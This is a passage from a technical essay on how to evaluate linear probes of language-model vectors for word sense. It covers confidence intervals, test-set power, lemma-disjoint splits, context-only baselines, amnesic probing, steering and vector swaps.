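If only BERT were right on 13 words and only frequency were right on 10, BERT's accuracy lead would be 2.4 points with a standard error of 3.8, and the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 10. The formula for this standard error doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't an average over items. Resampling the test items many times and recalculating the F1 gap each time can provide an interval instead.

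### Many sentences, few words

All these formulas assume independent items. Tokens of the same word aren't independent, because a probe that separates the senses of "bank" well will tend to get most "bank" sentences right. Let dᵢ be 1 if only the probe is right on token i, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise. A standard error that allows for groups is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_words ( Σ_tokens (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

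where d̄ is the average of all the dᵢ. The inner sum adds up a word's deviations before squaring, so errors that go the same way within a word count for more. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the grouped standard error of a model's score was about three times the ordinary one.

Loureiro and colleagues test only 20 nouns, so the margin of error is larger than the fraction of a point that their roughly 10,000 test sentences might suggest. Treating each noun's result as one observation gives an interval of about −3 to 3 points for BERT's lead over fastText on accuracy, and about 4 to 15 points on average recall. Either system could therefore lead by a few points on accuracy for other nouns.

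According to Bowyer and colleagues, the grouped formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. The equivalent here is to resample whole words, each with all its sentences.

### The best of many layers

Choosing a probe's best layer by test score gives a 12-layer model 12 chances at a lucky score, compared with one for log frequency. If the layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be too high by about 1.6 standard errors on average, or 6 points on 126 words. In practice, layers make many of the same errors, but even with a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, the bias would be about 2 points, as large as BERT's lead over frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki avoided this problem by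 choosing layers on their development set.

Measured biases vary widely. Acharya and colleagues divided their data by word and chose the layer for each test part by its scores on the other parts. Picking the best layer by its test score instead would have added 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings and found an average bias of 0.034, with a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the bias changed whether the best layer beat the output layer. But *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no bias from choosing a probe's settings. Ordinary cross-validation scored 0.005 higher for one language model and 0.026 lower for another than a nested version, which chooses the settings inside each training set.

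### How many test words a small gap needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for the smallest gap that McNemar's test detects with 80% power:

gap = 2.80 √(q/n)

where q is the share of items on which the two predictors disagree in correctness. Solving for n gives the number of independent test words needed.

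| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,930 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

With 126 words, the smallest reliably detectable gap in accuracy between two methods is about 8 points if they disagree on 10% of the words, and 11 points if they disagree on 20%. Card and colleagues conclude that on an existing language test with 147 items, a new system would need to beat the best one by about 5 points for the difference to be reliably detectable. They assumed that strong systems agree on most items, which makes smaller gaps detectable.

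Small test sets also exaggerate the gaps that turn out to be significant. If BERT and frequency gave different answers on 13 of the 126 words, the gap would be significant only if one of them was right on at least 11 of the 13, a lead of at least 7 points. A true lead of 2 points could then be significant only if the measured lead were more than three times as large.

SemCor doesn't have enough words to detect a 2-point gap in the polysemy test. The study's 836 words already include every single-sense word that occurs there at least ten times. Cross-validation could use all 836 as test words and bring the detectable gap down to 3 or 4 points. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the probes for different folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the standard deviation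 expected from chance by 1.4.

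## When training and test words overlap or differ in distribution

If the same words appear in the training and test data, a probe can score well by memorizing each word's label. Testing on new words prevents this, but test data can also differ from training data in unhelpful ways, such as by coming from texts where a word's usual sense is different. Either problem can change a probe's lead over its baseline even when the language model stays the same.

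### Recalling a word's label

A linear probe can easily memorise word labels because word vectors have many dimensions. With BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, it can usually fit even random labels for 768 words. A word's vector changes from sentence to sentence, but the word can usually still be identified from it. A log-frequency classifier has only one cut-off, so it can't give different labels to two words with the same count.

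Suppose a dataset has 700 words with ten sentences each, and half of the words have several senses. The vectors encode each word's identity and frequency, but no other information about its number of senses. Log frequency predicts with 77% accuracy whether a word has several senses. The table compares two ways of using 80% of the data for training.

| Split | "Hotel" sentences | Probe | Log frequency | Gap |
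|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | About eight in training, two in test | Near 100% | 77% | About 23 points |
| By word | All ten on the same side | 77% at best | 77% | None |

The second method, a lemma-disjoint split, keeps all forms of a dictionary word in the same set, so "walk" can't be in the training data if "walked" is in the test data. The 23-point gap under the first method comes entirely from memorised words.

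A deep tree can also memorise individual words if it is given exact counts, since few words share a count such as 1,204,512. A lemma-disjoint split, in which no lemma appears in both the training and test sets, solves this problem for both the probe and the tree.

### Memorised category words

The best-known early study of this problem concerns hypernyms, words for a broader category. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, examined classifiers that used static vectors to decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies its hypernym "animal". They suspected that a classifier trained on many correct pairs ending in "animal" would label almost any pair ending in "animal" as correct.

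In one study, classifiers received only the identity of the second word. Adding word vectors raised the F1 score by 0 to 0.164 on random splits of five datasets. On the largest dataset, the score was 0.960 with or without vectors. When no word appeared in both the training and test data, the best score on that dataset was 0.665.

Some of that drop may come from having less training data. Splitting pairs by word discards every pair with one word in the training set and the other in the test set, which was about half of the data here. A fairer comparison would train the random-split classifier on an equally small sample.

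Even with new words, the classifiers mostly ignored the first word of each pair. Levy and colleagues gave them mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal", and they accepted these almost as often as correct ones. The arithmetic of a linear classifier explains why. If it receives the two vectors x and y side by side, its score is

u·x + v·y

with one set of weights for each word. The scores for "cat–animal" and "banana–fruit" therefore have the same sum as those for "cat–fruit" and "banana–animal". If both correct pairs are above the cut-off, at least one of the wrong pairs must be too. The classifier can learn which words tend to name categories, but not which category a word belongs to. A lemma-disjoint split does not reveal this failure, because being a category word is a property that carries over to new words.

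Decision trees are also vulnerable to overlap between training and test words. In *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016), a random forest classified up to 100% of mismatched pairs as valid when the pairs reused hypernyms from its training data. Adding 3,200 mismatched pairs to the dataset lowered the forest's cross-validated score from 90.7% to 84%.

*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) split its data by word and kept only 28,295 of 70,679 pairs. Later studies found ways to discard fewer. *RankAlign* (2025) treats words as points in a network and pairs as the links between them, then uses an algorithm that looks for a division cutting few links. It kept 3,095 of about 4,000 pairs. *Instantiation* (2018) divides the test pairs into many small groups and, for each group, removes only the training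 pairs that share a word with it. These methods are unnecessary when each label belongs to a single word, because each word can go into either the training set or the test set.

The choice of training and test split can also determine whether contextual vectors appear better than static ones. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to recognise hypernym pairs, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs. They used two versions of the test data. The more specific word in each pair was new in both versions, but the hypernym was new in only one.

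| Vectors | Hypernym seen in training | New hypernym |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Best static vectors | 62.5% | 58.2% |

BERT's lead falls from 30 points to 0.3. Simple recall of category words can't explain the high score, because a classifier given only BERT's vector for the hypernym scored 48%. More likely, the network learned a separate rule for each familiar category, such as what the vectors of buildings have in common. Such rules would still contain information about meaning, and the network applied them to new words. But the experiment gives little evidence that BERT's vectors encode a general "is a kind of" relation that such a network can extract.

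### When the baseline can memorise too

When the same words appear in the training and test sets, a probe's lead over log frequency widens, but its lead over a baseline that can also identify words can shrink. One such baseline is the same probe trained on vectors from a random encoder, which has the language model's architecture but random weights. These vectors still depend on the input word, so the probe can use them to recall labels it saw in training.

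Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, studied this effect in 17 datasets. In edge probing, a classifier labels words, phrases or pairs of phrases from their vectors alone. One task is to decide whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation. If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, the classifier can memorise that label and use it in the test.

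They removed the test items that this kind of recall would solve and scored the same trained probes on the rest. The table shows how much higher a linear probe scored on BERT than on a random encoder. The differences for the full test sets are calculated from the published scores on the remaining items and the percentage drops. Scores are accuracies, except for properties of participants, which use F1.

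| Dataset | Items solved by recall | BERT's lead, all items | BERT's lead, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 14 points | 34 points |
| Names (OntoNotes) | 71% | 42 points | 52 points |
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 31 points | 59 points |
| Properties of participants (SPR-1) | 5% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 34 points | 33 points |

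On the CoNLL names, BERT's accuracy fell from 97% to 88%, while the random encoder's fell from 83% to 54%. The random encoder's accuracy fell by a larger percentage than BERT's on 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, recall could solve fewer than a third of the items. Researchers had often taken similar scores for trained and random encoders as a sign that the probe was learning the task itself. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that repeated items in the datasets explain much of the similarity.

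The larger leads are also biased estimates, because the filter keeps exactly the items that a lookup table gets wrong. The 34-point lead on CoNLL is for the 13% of items that are hardest for a memorising classifier. A lemma-disjoint split would test new words without selecting the ones with surprising labels. Filtering can also change the mix of labels. In a dataset about which phrases refer to the same thing, 78% of test items had the label "no", and the linear probes' accuracy rose after filtering.

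### When the words have to overlap

Word-sense probes can rarely be tested on lemmas absent from the training data, because a probe trained to separate the two senses of "bank" has no weights for the senses of "mouse". The most-frequent-sense baseline is therefore needed to rule out mere word recognition, since a probe that only recognised words could not reliably beat it.

In *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders* (2020), Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a linear classifier on SemCor, using BERT's frozen final layer as input, and tested it on five standard datasets. It scored 73.7, compared with 65.5 for a baseline that chooses each word's most frequent sense in the training data. For words missing from SemCor, the classifier fell back on WordNet's first sense, so it and a baseline that always chooses that sense both scored 84.9.

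The 8-point lead combines two very different results. When a word had its most frequent sense, the classifier scored 94.9 and the first-sense baseline 100. When it had another sense, the classifier scored 37.0 and the baseline 0. If a share p of the test items have the most frequent sense, and the classifier does equally well on each group whatever the mix, its lead in points is approximately

37.0(1 − p) − 5.1p = 37.0 − 42.1p

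The lead is 16 points when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0.88, and above that the baseline scores higher. At p = 0.65, roughly the real share, the formula gives a lead of 9.6 points, which is about a point too high. A new collection of texts could therefore double the lead or erase it, even with the same classifier and the same BERT model.

### When the usual sense changes

A new domain can also change which sense is most common. Suppose someone trains a probe for "mouse" on nature writing, where 90% of uses mean the animal. The probe correctly labels 98% of the animal uses and 70% of the device uses. In computer reviews, 90% of uses mean the device.

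| Test data | Baseline | Probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature writing | 90.0% | 95.2% | 5.2 points |
| Computer reviews | 10.0% | 72.8% | 62.8 points |
| Computer reviews, with unfamiliar contexts that halve the probe's success on devices | 10.0% | 41.3% | 31.3 points |
| Computer reviews, with a baseline that uses their sense counts | 90.0% | 72.8% | −17.2 points |

The probe looks far better against the baseline in the second row than in the first, even though its accuracy is 22 points lower. This is almost entirely because the baseline uses out-of-date counts. With counts from the new domain, the baseline beats the probe, but it then has information about that domain that the probe lacks. The fairest comparison gives the new sense frequencies to both or to neither.

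Pasini and Navigli developed two methods that estimate those sense frequencies from a collection of unlabelled sentences. The estimates outperformed the strongest most-frequent-sense baselines in several languages and on domain-specific test sets. Pasini and Navigli also note that knowing the correct distribution can improve a disambiguation system's score by many points. A probe could use the estimates by adjusting the constant for each sense without changing its other weights.

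The probe's performance may also drop more than the baseline's on a new collection. This happened with Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's essay probes, whose lead over a tree baseline shrank by about two thirds. A tree that uses essay length needs little change if longer essays are better in every collection, but a probe with hundreds of weights may have learned details of the original collection, such as its topics.

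### Test sets of rare senses

Some datasets change the sense distribution on purpose. *FEWS* (Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer, 2021) takes its example sentences from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that gives examples for both rare and common senses. Each of the 10,000 test sentences illustrates a different sense. Half of these senses have training examples, about two each on average, and the other half have none.

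| Test senses | Most frequent sense | Linear probe on BERT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training examples | 51.5% | 72.1% | 20.7 points |
| No training examples | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| All | 25.7% | 36.1% | 10.3 points |

The probe's 72.1% is close to the earlier BERT classifier's 73.7% on the standard datasets, but the baseline is 14 points lower than it was on those datasets. The probe's wider lead therefore probably comes more from the balanced senses than from BERT, although the two tests use different dictionaries and can't be compared exactly. The baseline still scores over 50% because, as Blevins and colleagues point out, even a dictionary's examples are spread less evenly across senses than one might expect.

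A classifier with one set of weights per sense can't learn to recognise a sense without examples of it, whatever the vectors contain, so the tie at zero doesn't show that BERT's vectors lack information about the other senses. Including those items in the average halves the lead. A different system, which fine-tunes BERT to match each word with dictionary definitions, scored 66.5% on them, so the sentences contained enough information to identify many of the senses.

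*Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Maru, Conia and colleagues, 2022) introduces an even more extreme test set, 42D, with 370 items from 42 subject areas. The correct sense is never WordNet's first sense and never occurs in SemCor, so a most-frequent-sense baseline and an ordinary linear probe trained on SemCor must both score zero. The best of seven more elaborate systems scored 54.1 on 42D, compared with 81.6 on a corrected version of the standard data.

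These systems were biased towards common senses, which a mixed test set partly hides. In the original standard data, WordNet's first sense was correct for 65% of items, but the seven systems chose it for 69 to 81%. On the 541 items that all seven got wrong, they chose it for 63 to 80%, although it was correct for only 2%. This second comparison exaggerates the bias, because selecting items that every system got wrong also selects items where the obvious answer is wrong. Earlier systems had the same bias. In *Addressing the MFS Bias in WSD Systems*, Postma, Izquierdo and colleagues trained a random forest to decide when a system should choose the most frequent sense.

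A probe with this bias will beat the baselines on rare senses by a smaller margin than its vectors would allow. Rare-sense test sets are therefore most useful when the probe has been trained on some examples of each sense and the results for common senses are shown alongside.

### Changing the data to remove a cue

Researchers can also choose test data that make a suspected cue useless. If the baseline falls to chance and the probe does not, the probe must be using something else. Garg applied this reasoning to probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. These probes use a language model's vectors to separate true statements from false ones. The baseline classifiers received only counts of the short sequences of letters and words in each statement.

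For statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the wording alone predicted truth with 97 to 99% accuracy. A high probe score on new statements of the same kind would therefore be weak evidence about what the model encodes. The table shows the results when the training and test statements were of different kinds. The two probe columns are for models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

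| Training statements | Test statements | Wording | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their countries, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities and their countries, plain only | The same, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

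In the first two rows, the baseline scores at chance and the probes score 0.96 to 0.99. Whatever the probes learned about numbers or cities also works for translations, which is strong evidence against an explanation based on wording. The probes could still be detecting some other property that correlates with truth. For example, true statements may be more probable as text, and counts of letters and words would be a poor test of that.

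The last two rows show how a mismatch between training and test data can mislead. The wording baseline scored 0.00 on a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing would score about 0.50. Reversing its answers would give a perfect score, so it had found a reliable cue whose meaning reversed in the new data. The larger model's 0.55 is 55 points above that baseline but still near chance. The smaller model's 0.07 suggests that its probe relied on a cue that reversed in the same way. Something similar happened with the cities. The negated dataset repeats each statement with "not" and the opposite label, so a classifier that had memorised the original pairs would get the negated statements wrong.

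Training on both versions of a statement makes such cues much less useful, because a cue that predicts "true" in one version predicts "false" in the other. Both successful transfers used training data of this kind.

These experiments concern whole statements rather than words. A word-level version could use ambiguous words that share a pair of meanings. "Mouse", "crane" and "bug" can each mean an animal or a piece of equipment (a bug can be a hidden microphone). One could train a probe to distinguish the two meanings in sentences with "mouse" and "crane", then test it on sentences with "bug", using equal numbers of each meaning. Unlike ordinary sense labels, these apply to all three words, so a lemma-disjoint split is possible.

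A predictor given only the word "bug" would score 50%, even if it knew the word's frequency and usual meaning. A probe that scored well above 50% would have found a distinction that depends on the sentence and carries over between words. The strongest baseline would be a bag of words, since "wings" might suggest an animal near either "crane" or "bug". Choosing test sentences that share few such words with the training sentences would weaken that baseline, ideally to chance.

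## Whether the difference comes from the word, its context or information the model uses

Suppose a probe labels "mouse" as the animal or the device, and still outperforms the baselines after every control so far. The model's vectors then contain information about the sentence that the baselines lack. But that information could be only that "wireless" appears next to "mouse". In that case the probe does the disambiguation, and the language model has only copied information about the neighboring word into the vector for "mouse".

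A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose a model does nothing except add a fraction α of each neighbour's static embedding to the word's own:

h = e(mouse) + α Σ e(neighbour)

A linear probe with weights w then computes

w·h = w·e(mouse) + α Σ w·e(neighbour)

The first term is the same in every sentence. The other terms form a bag of words, in which "wireless" and "batteries" move the sum towards the device and "cat" moves it towards the animal. This probe could easily beat any baseline that uses only the word.

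### Reading the neighbours from a word's vector

Real vectors carry traces like these. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained small neural networks to name a word's neighbors from that word's vector alone. The networks had 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible answers. The table shows their accuracy in percent, using BERT's best layer for each column.

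| Vector | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, static | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| BERT, best layer | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |

The static vectors score above zero because some words tend to appear next to the same words, as "according" does with "to". BERT's vectors reveal the next word 62% of the time, about three quarters as often as they reveal the word itself. They may be more useful to a probe than this figure suggests, since naming "battery" instead of "batteries" counts as an error here but would identify the device just as well.

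Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a context-only hypothesis, on which a probe succeeds by using nothing but the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that none of the usual baselines can reject it:

- Random word vectors and control tasks with random labels test only how much a probe can memorise.
- Static embeddings contain no information about the particular sentence, so a lead over them could come entirely from the neighbours.
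- A random encoder does mix in the neighbours, but a trained model may preserve them more clearly, or preserve different ones. Even BERT's own layers differ in this way: the next word is easiest to read from layer 3, and words two places away from layer 6.

Restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem either. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that probes trained on up to 1,024 examples were better at naming the grammatical relation between two words when they used BERT's static layer instead of its sixth layer. This may be because a probe quickly learns words like "the" from static vectors. If the sixth layer made grammatical structure easy to read, its lead over the static layer should have been largest for the most restricted probes.

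Their results also show that differences in vector size can distort comparisons. ELMo's static vectors have 512 numbers each, and its first-layer vectors have 1,024. Repeating each static vector to make it 1,024 numbers long adds no information, but it was enough to put the static vectors ahead of the first layer early in training. By the end of training, the first layer led by 13 points and the repetition made almost no difference.

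### What a context baseline can rule out

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that no baseline can establish linguistic structure until we fully understand the model. This seems right for a claim as broad as "the vectors contain structure", because the baseline could always be missing a useful feature that nobody has thought of. But a baseline can still rule out a specific explanation, such as the context-only hypothesis.

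A linear probe on contextual vectors can be compared with a linear classifier trained on the static embeddings of the neighbouring words, with separate weights for each position. The classifier receives exact information about those words, which the contextual vector preserves only in part. If the contextual probe still performs better, and both had enough training data, a weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings does not explain its advantage.

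Johansson's Swedish study comes close to this test. The probes on BERT's vectors beat a linear classifier that used the surrounding words by 12 points, which is good evidence against the simplest context-only explanation. The lead may be somewhat inflated, though, if that classifier treated every context word as a separate item. It could then learn that "money" indicates one sense of "bank" without learning anything about "cash", whereas static embeddings would give the two words similar vectors.

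The study of emphasis in speech is harder to interpret, because the context baseline that matched the linear probe on Qwen's vectors was a recurrent network, which can itself combine words in complicated ways. If a weighted sum of the same words scored much lower than the probe, that would mean Qwen does some of the combining.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a vector contains a number that is high whenever a neighbouring word relates to money, that number could be called a trace of the context or the beginning of a word sense. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe a continuum between useless vectors and vectors that represent linguistic structure directly, and they suggest treating the vectors as containing features that help more or less with a task. That fits the modest reading of "encodes", on which a linear function of the vector beats the stated baselines. Their experiments concern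 grammar, however. For word senses, the context-only explanation is probably a stronger objection, since one topical word often identifies the sense.

### Hiding the word or the sentence

How far can a model get with only the word, or only its context? Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, trained BERT on several tasks in four ways: with the full input, with the target word alone, with the sentence but a mask symbol in place of the target, and with everything masked. In the last condition BERT can learn only how common each label is. From the four scores they calculate

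context bias = (context only − labels only) / (full − labels only)

word bias = (word only − labels only) / (full − labels only)

A context bias of 0.9 means that the context alone achieves 90% of what BERT gains from the full input. The two biases can add up to more than 1, because the word and its context may provide the same information. The table gives averages over three runs on development data.

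| Task | Word bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Sense disambiguation: choose among the word's own senses | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| AM2iCo: do an English and a Chinese word in context mean the same? | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Sense retrieval: find the sense among all of WordNet's | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| AIDA: find the Wikipedia page for a name | 0.91 | 0.24 |
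| COMETA: find the medical concept for a term in an online post | 1.02 | 0.03 |

BERT did slightly better on WiC without seeing the target word. At the other extreme, context was useless or harmful for medical terms, which are rarely ambiguous. In a similar medical task, one text mentioned two kinds of orchid, "Miltonia" and "Miltoniopsis". BERT identified "Miltoniopsis" correctly when it saw only that word, but chose the entry for "Miltonia" when it saw the whole sentence.

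The context bias is 0.87 for sense disambiguation and 0.24 for sense retrieval, although both tasks use the same training and test data. In disambiguation, the candidate definitions all belong to the masked word, so masking it removes little information. In retrieval, the model has to identify the masked word. How important context appears therefore depends heavily on the format of the task.

A high word bias can also come from memorisation. XL-WiC extends WiC to other languages. In its German part, both sentences always contain the same word, so the word alone shouldn't reveal whether its sense changes. The word bias was nevertheless 0.90. On average, 87% of a word's examples had the same answer, so BERT could learn the usual answer for each word.

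Liu and colleagues gave people the same masked inputs on four of the tasks. On AM2iCo, people scored 69% from context alone, 68.5% from the words alone and 87.9% from both. BERT scored 66%, 61% and 71%. People and BERT did about equally well from context alone, but adding the words raised people's accuracy by 19 points and BERT's by only 5. Context bias, the share of above-chance accuracy that context alone achieves, was 0.50 for people and about 0.76 for BERT, with chance at 50%. Only two people worked on each version of a task, so the human figures are rough.

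WiC pairs "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "The breed of tulip" and labels the two uses of "breed" as different senses. A person who saw the sentences without the word guessed "type" for both, and reasonably answered that the meaning was the same. BERT answered "different" whether the word was "breed" or "type", which suggests that it did not account for the change of word. Liu and colleagues found 11 cases in which a person's guess changed the correct answer, and BERT kept its original answer in 7 of them.

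These models were fine-tuned, so their scores indicate what the datasets allow, not what frozen vectors contain. An equivalent test for a linear probe would train it on three kinds of vector: the word in its sentence, the word alone, and the mask symbol in the word's place. The mask vector still carries some information about meaning, because BERT learned to predict the missing word from it. In "The cat chased the …", the vector at the gap probably already suggests a small animal. If the probe did equally well with the mask, the label would depend on the context, but the probe might be using either a neighbouring word's identity or BERT's guess about the missing word.

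### A noun's meaning in another word's vector

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* looks for one word's meaning in the vectors of the other words in the sentence. Its sentences all have five words and the same structure, like "The doctor opened the letter", and a linear probe predicts whether the subject or the object is animate. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, at each position. Sheared-Llama is a 1.3-billion-parameter model that processes text from left to right.

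| Property and model | The | doctor | opened | the | letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject animate, BERT-large | 94.4 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| Subject animate, Sheared-Llama | 54.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.9 |
| Object animate, BERT-large | 92.5 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Object animate, Sheared-Llama | 53.9 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 47.9 | 100 |

In 92.5% of sentences, BERT's vector for the first "the" shows whether the object is animate, although the object comes four words later. Sheared-Llama's vectors contain no such information about later words but much about earlier ones. When the researchers gave BERT-base and Sheared-Llama each word by itself, a neural probe could still identify a noun's animacy from the noun itself, but its accuracy on the other words was between 48% and 53%.

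A probe can therefore detect a property of one word in another word's vector. A probe trained on verbs to detect actions by living beings could score well by using information about the subject in the verb's vector. These results don't show whether the vector for "opened" contains the identity of "doctor" or something more general about living things. If the same nouns occur in the training and test sentences, either would be enough for the probe to score well.

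The study also compares vectors with and without context on properties of the probed word itself. With BERT-base and a neural probe, context raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.9% on whether a verb describes an event with a natural endpoint, and from 83.0% to 91.7% on whether it describes something that lasts. The correlation with human ratings of concreteness in context rose from 0.71 to 0.82. If guessing scores about 50% on the verb tasks, vectors without context achieve roughly three quarters of the improvement over guessing that vectors with context do. For concreteness, the squared correlation without context is also roughly three quarters of that with context, though the test had only 87 sentences.

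### How long word form persists

Information about a word's spelling can also be mistaken for information about its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests this with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

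Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed often, and failures continued even in the last layers. Models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name. They had much more trouble when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or who did what to whom.

One might expect the vectors to gain meaning as they lose word form. But around the middle of the network, where a linear probe had most difficulty identifying the input token, the models' results on many semantic tasks also stagnated or fell. The same layers had the most failures caused by shared wording. So wording could influence similarity most where a probe read it least well. (The comparison isn't exact, because the similarity tests used vectors for whole texts and the probe used vectors for individual tokens.)

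The effect also appears in BERTScore, a metric that grades summaries by comparing contextual vectors. It scored a distractor with similar wording at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. This is a reason to test word-sense probes on sentences that share most of their words but use the target word in different senses.

### Removing information to see whether the model needs it

Even if a probe detects word sense itself, it may rely on information the language model doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the vector both indicate whether "mouse" means the animal, but the next layer uses only one of them. A probe could use the other and be right every time, even though changing that number would have no effect on the model.

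Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test for this. They remove a property from BERT's representations and measure how much worse the model becomes at a task such as predicting words. A basic way to remove a property is to train a linear probe for it and subtract the part of each vector that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every word. Researchers can train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task. A large accuracy gap therefore does not show how much the model depends on the information.

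If polysemy and frequency lie along similar directions, removing the polysemy direction also removes some information about frequency, and that loss might cause the damage. Removing any direction may do some harm, so a fair comparison would also remove random directions and, separately, the frequency direction. Even if removal does no damage, the model may still use information about polysemy in a non-linear form that this procedure leaves in place.

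### Steering that only the probe can see

Steering adds information instead of removing it. Li and Subramani computed the difference between the average vectors of two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing" forms, and added a multiple of it to the vectors of test words. In most models and layers, the predicted inflection changed for 98 to 100% of words.

However, the predictions came from their trained linear probe, not from the language model. The probe prefers "-ing" to "-ed" when

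(w_ing − w_ed)·h > 0

Adding a steering vector s changes the left side by (w_ing − w_ed)·s, the same amount for every word. If the probe separates the two averages at all, adding the difference between them moves the left side in the right direction, and adding a large enough multiple flips every prediction. This would happen even if the language model never used inflection. Li and Subramani acknowledge in their limitations that they measured the probe's response and not the model's output.

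DeBERTa-v3-Large was the exception. Steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way through the network, although the probe still identified inflections there with 96% accuracy. The averages may poorly approximate the directions that the probe uses in that layer. High probe accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that simple steering will work, even when the probe is used to measure the result.

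### When vectors converge and predictions diverge

Scott and colleagues measured the language model's own next-word predictions by applying its final output step to intermediate vectors, a method known as the logit lens. The vectors for a word's two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average divergence between the two predictions, which would be 0 if they were identical, rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones.

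The two trends are compatible because cosine distance depends on everything in the vectors, while a prediction can depend on a small part. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and only the second indicates the sense. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine distance of 1. If the shared first number grows to 10, the distance falls to 0.02, but a linear probe would still separate the senses perfectly by using the second number. Scott and colleagues did not train probes, and say their measurements leave open whether a linear function could read the sense at each layer. The late convergence is therefore no reason to expect a probe to fail there, though it could make methods that compare whole vectors by cosine similarity less accurate.

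To test whether the model uses the vectors, the researchers replaced a word's vector in one sentence with the same word's vector from another, then let the model finish its calculation. The table shows the share of the model's ten most likely next tokens that then matched the ten for the sentence that supplied the vector. The figures are for words whose meanings are unrelated, and the ranges cover swaps in both directions.

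| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The early figures probably reflect little or no effect, since Scott and colleagues chose sentence pairs whose predictions already overlapped by up to 40%. The design may nearly guarantee the late figures, because these models predict the next token from the current word's final vector. If the predictions in the table are for the token right after the swapped word, a swap in the last layer replaces everything that determines them, whatever the vector contains.

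Swaps in the middle layers provide better evidence, because most of the model's top predictions follow the new vector even though many layers remain in which it could draw on the original sentence. The model is clearly using something in that vector. But a swap transfers the whole vector, including any traces of neighbouring words, so it doesn't show that the model used the word's sense.

A narrower swap would connect the probe to the model's behaviour. If g is the vector from the other sentence and w holds the weights of a linear probe for the sense, one can change only the part of h that the probe reads:

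h′ = h + ((w·g − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives h′ the same score as g, and everything at right angles to w stays the same. If this change makes a model that has just read about a cat and a mouse expect words like "pad" or "button", and changes of equal size in random directions don't, then the model uses the direction the probe found. To check that this direction doesn't just reflect one neighbouring word, one could train the probe on sentences with one set of clue words and make the swaps in sentences with another.
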